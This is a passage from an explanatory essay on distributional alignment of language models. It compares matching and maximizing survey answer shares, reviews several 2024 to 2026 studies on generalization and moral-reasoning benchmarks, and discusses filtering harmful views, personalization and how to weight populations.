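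Predicting individuals can produce this result even if every prediction is sensible. The best single guess for each person is their most likely answer, so a view that is nobody's most likely answer disappears from the total. The study's method made this more likely, because it used a temperature of 0.2 and took the most common of ten predictions for each person. But a simple statistical model that also made one prediction per person, from the same six facts, came much closer to the real distribution. Its Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to match that distribution, was 0.16, compared with 0.38 to 0.67 for the language models.

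Better predictions of individuals don't guarantee a better distribution either. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccines, a more formal prompt made Claude's predictions of individual answers more accurate but moved its overall distribution further from the real one.

### Carrying over to new questions

Matching would be of little use if developers had to survey people on every question a model might receive. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. In the drinks example, this training would maximize the formula for the seeds' long-run growth rate, apart from a constant, so the best policy is again to answer "coffee" 70% of the time.

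The trained model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions it had not seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced the original model's distance only to 0.17, because it can't correct answers that are ranked in the wrong order. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

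The training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. A second version, trained on short answers from surveys for a television quiz, did better on that test but often cut stories short and told jokes without the punchline. It still matched people poorly on new quiz questions, with a total variation distance of 0.67.

Results on new questions also vary between models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested four models on international survey questions from 131 countries. Training on the answer shares for other questions gave a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.217 with one model and 0.539 with another. Their own method needs no opinion data for training. It constructs demographic groups from population statistics, generates several viewpoints for each group and averages the resulting answers. Its distances ranged from 0.270 to 0.292 across the four models,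 compared with 0.327 to 0.417 for asking each model to answer for a country.

Developers can also correct a model's estimates without retraining it. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used regression to estimate how a model's shares typically differ from people's. On new questions, this correction raised alignment scores by 16.3% on average across 15 models, and one to ten example distributions could be enough. But the match worsened for some demographic groups. The method corrects only the estimated shares and leaves the model's own answers unchanged.

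In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning made the spread of simulated answers more realistic, but the full distributions still didn't match people's. In a statistical test, the simulated answers differed from people's on 20 of 22 questions before fine-tuning and on 21 or all 22 afterwards, depending on the training data. Such a test can detect small differences in large samples, so these counts don't measure the size of the errors.

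### A test of moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers, so a method that preserves variety might do well on them. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with scoring rubrics written by people. A reply gains points for merits, such as considering everyone affected, and loses points for faults. One part covers practical dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a theory such as utilitarianism.

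The table shows the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, after different kinds of training. FlowRL trains the model to produce outputs with probabilities that rise with reward, and the other methods train it to maximize reward.

| Training | Practical dilemmas | Moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 |
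| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 |

DAPO also did best with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that a model can score well on moral reasoning without a distribution-matching method. It doesn't show that maximizing is better in general, since FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO. DAPO changes how replies are sampled and how updates are limited during training, which may explain part of its lead.

The scores measure how well replies meet a rubric, not whether the model gives each answer as often as people do. If two resolutions of a dilemma earn equal points, a model that always recommends one of them scores as well as a model that varies between them. To test matching, the benchmark would need data on how many people favour each resolution.

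The rubrics may also favour one kind of reply. Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring replies to the moral dilemmas they examined were more alike than high-scoring solutions to maths problems. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities for praising a poor dress. Six replies, from models trained by three different methods, all covered both sides, as Overton pluralism requires, and then recommended honest, constructive criticism along with a private message to the brand. None of them recommended taking the offer.

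### Harmful and mistaken views

Matching gives a harmful view the same share of the answers as it has among people. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Suppose 56% of people treat an illness with rest, 24% with extra fluids and 20% with a dangerous home remedy. Removing the home remedy and rescaling the other shares leaves a 70/30 split between rest and fluids. For a factual question, only the correct answer should remain, so matching and maximizing give the same result.

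A filter that sometimes fails is riskier under matching. If it misses one in 100 attempts to recommend the dangerous remedy, and the system redraws after each one it catches, about one user in 400 still gets that advice. A maximizing system would always recommend rest. But if most people favoured the dangerous remedy, a maximizing system would recommend it every time unless a filter blocked it, so both policies need a filter.

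The filter has to judge answers by their content, because a rule that drops any answer with less than 5% support would remove harmless minority tastes and keep popular errors. Someone therefore has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that decision can exclude a minority as completely as maximizing does.

### Different answers for similar users

Under a 70/30 policy, two people who ask the same question get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The difference hardly matters when they are asking about drinks, but it would be hard to defend if they were customers requesting refunds for identical complaints, because each has a claim to the same treatment.

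A model can avoid the lottery by listing the options. If it offers coffee or tea, every user can get the same reply and still find an option they like. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) argues that alignment training already moves models in this direction, because aligned models give longer replies that combine information the base model would have spread over several samples. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model specifically to present several views.

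A list can create false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. A list also doesn't help when the system has to act, for example by ordering the drink.

Asking the user works in both situations. Suppose a right suggestion is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts c for the user's time and annoyance. Asking and then suggesting the right drink is worth 1 − c, compared with 0.7 for always suggesting coffee and 0.58 for matching, so asking is better than both when c is below 0.3. If 95% of people preferred coffee, asking would be best only when c was below 0.05.

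Personalization can save the question if the system has good enough evidence about the user. Suppose a clue identifies coffee drinkers and tea drinkers correctly 80% of the time. When it points to tea, the user prefers tea with probability

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

so the system should suggest tea. Following the clue gives the right suggestion 80% of the time. If the clue were right only 60% of the time, this probability would be 39%, and the system should suggest coffee to everyone.

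A demographic label may be too weak a clue to a user's preferences. Kambhatla and colleagues found that adding demographic details to a prompt didn't consistently bring a model's answers closer to those of the group. Assistant models can also exaggerate differences between groups, so personalization based on such labels could produce stereotypes. A user's stated preference or past choices are better evidence. Sorensen and colleagues would still limit what users can steer a model towards, excluding hate speech, for example.

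### Whose preferences to match

A 70/30 split is always relative to some population. Suppose 80% of people prefer coffee in a country of nine million, and 20% do in a country of one million. The target is 74% coffee if every person counts equally, and 50% if both countries do. Surveys can measure the share in each country, but they can't determine how to weight the countries.

Wu and colleagues matched national opinion slightly better when they gave every demographic group equal weight than when they weighted groups by size. They link this to larger prediction errors for the larger groups. The result supports using equal weights to estimate opinion with their method, but it doesn't justify giving small groups more influence over what a system does. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the effect of equal weights also depends on how the groups are defined, because splitting one perspective into two groups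 can double its influence.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with opinions people gave in a 2019 survey, so some of the measured error may come from changes in opinion.

Maximizing also requires choosing a population, since the majority view in one country can be a minority view in another. Listing the options makes the exact share of people who hold each view less important, but someone still has to decide whose views count as reasonable. Personalization avoids most of the problem when the user's preferences are known. When they aren't, a developer can let users name the population the system should represent, but still has to choose a default for those who don't.
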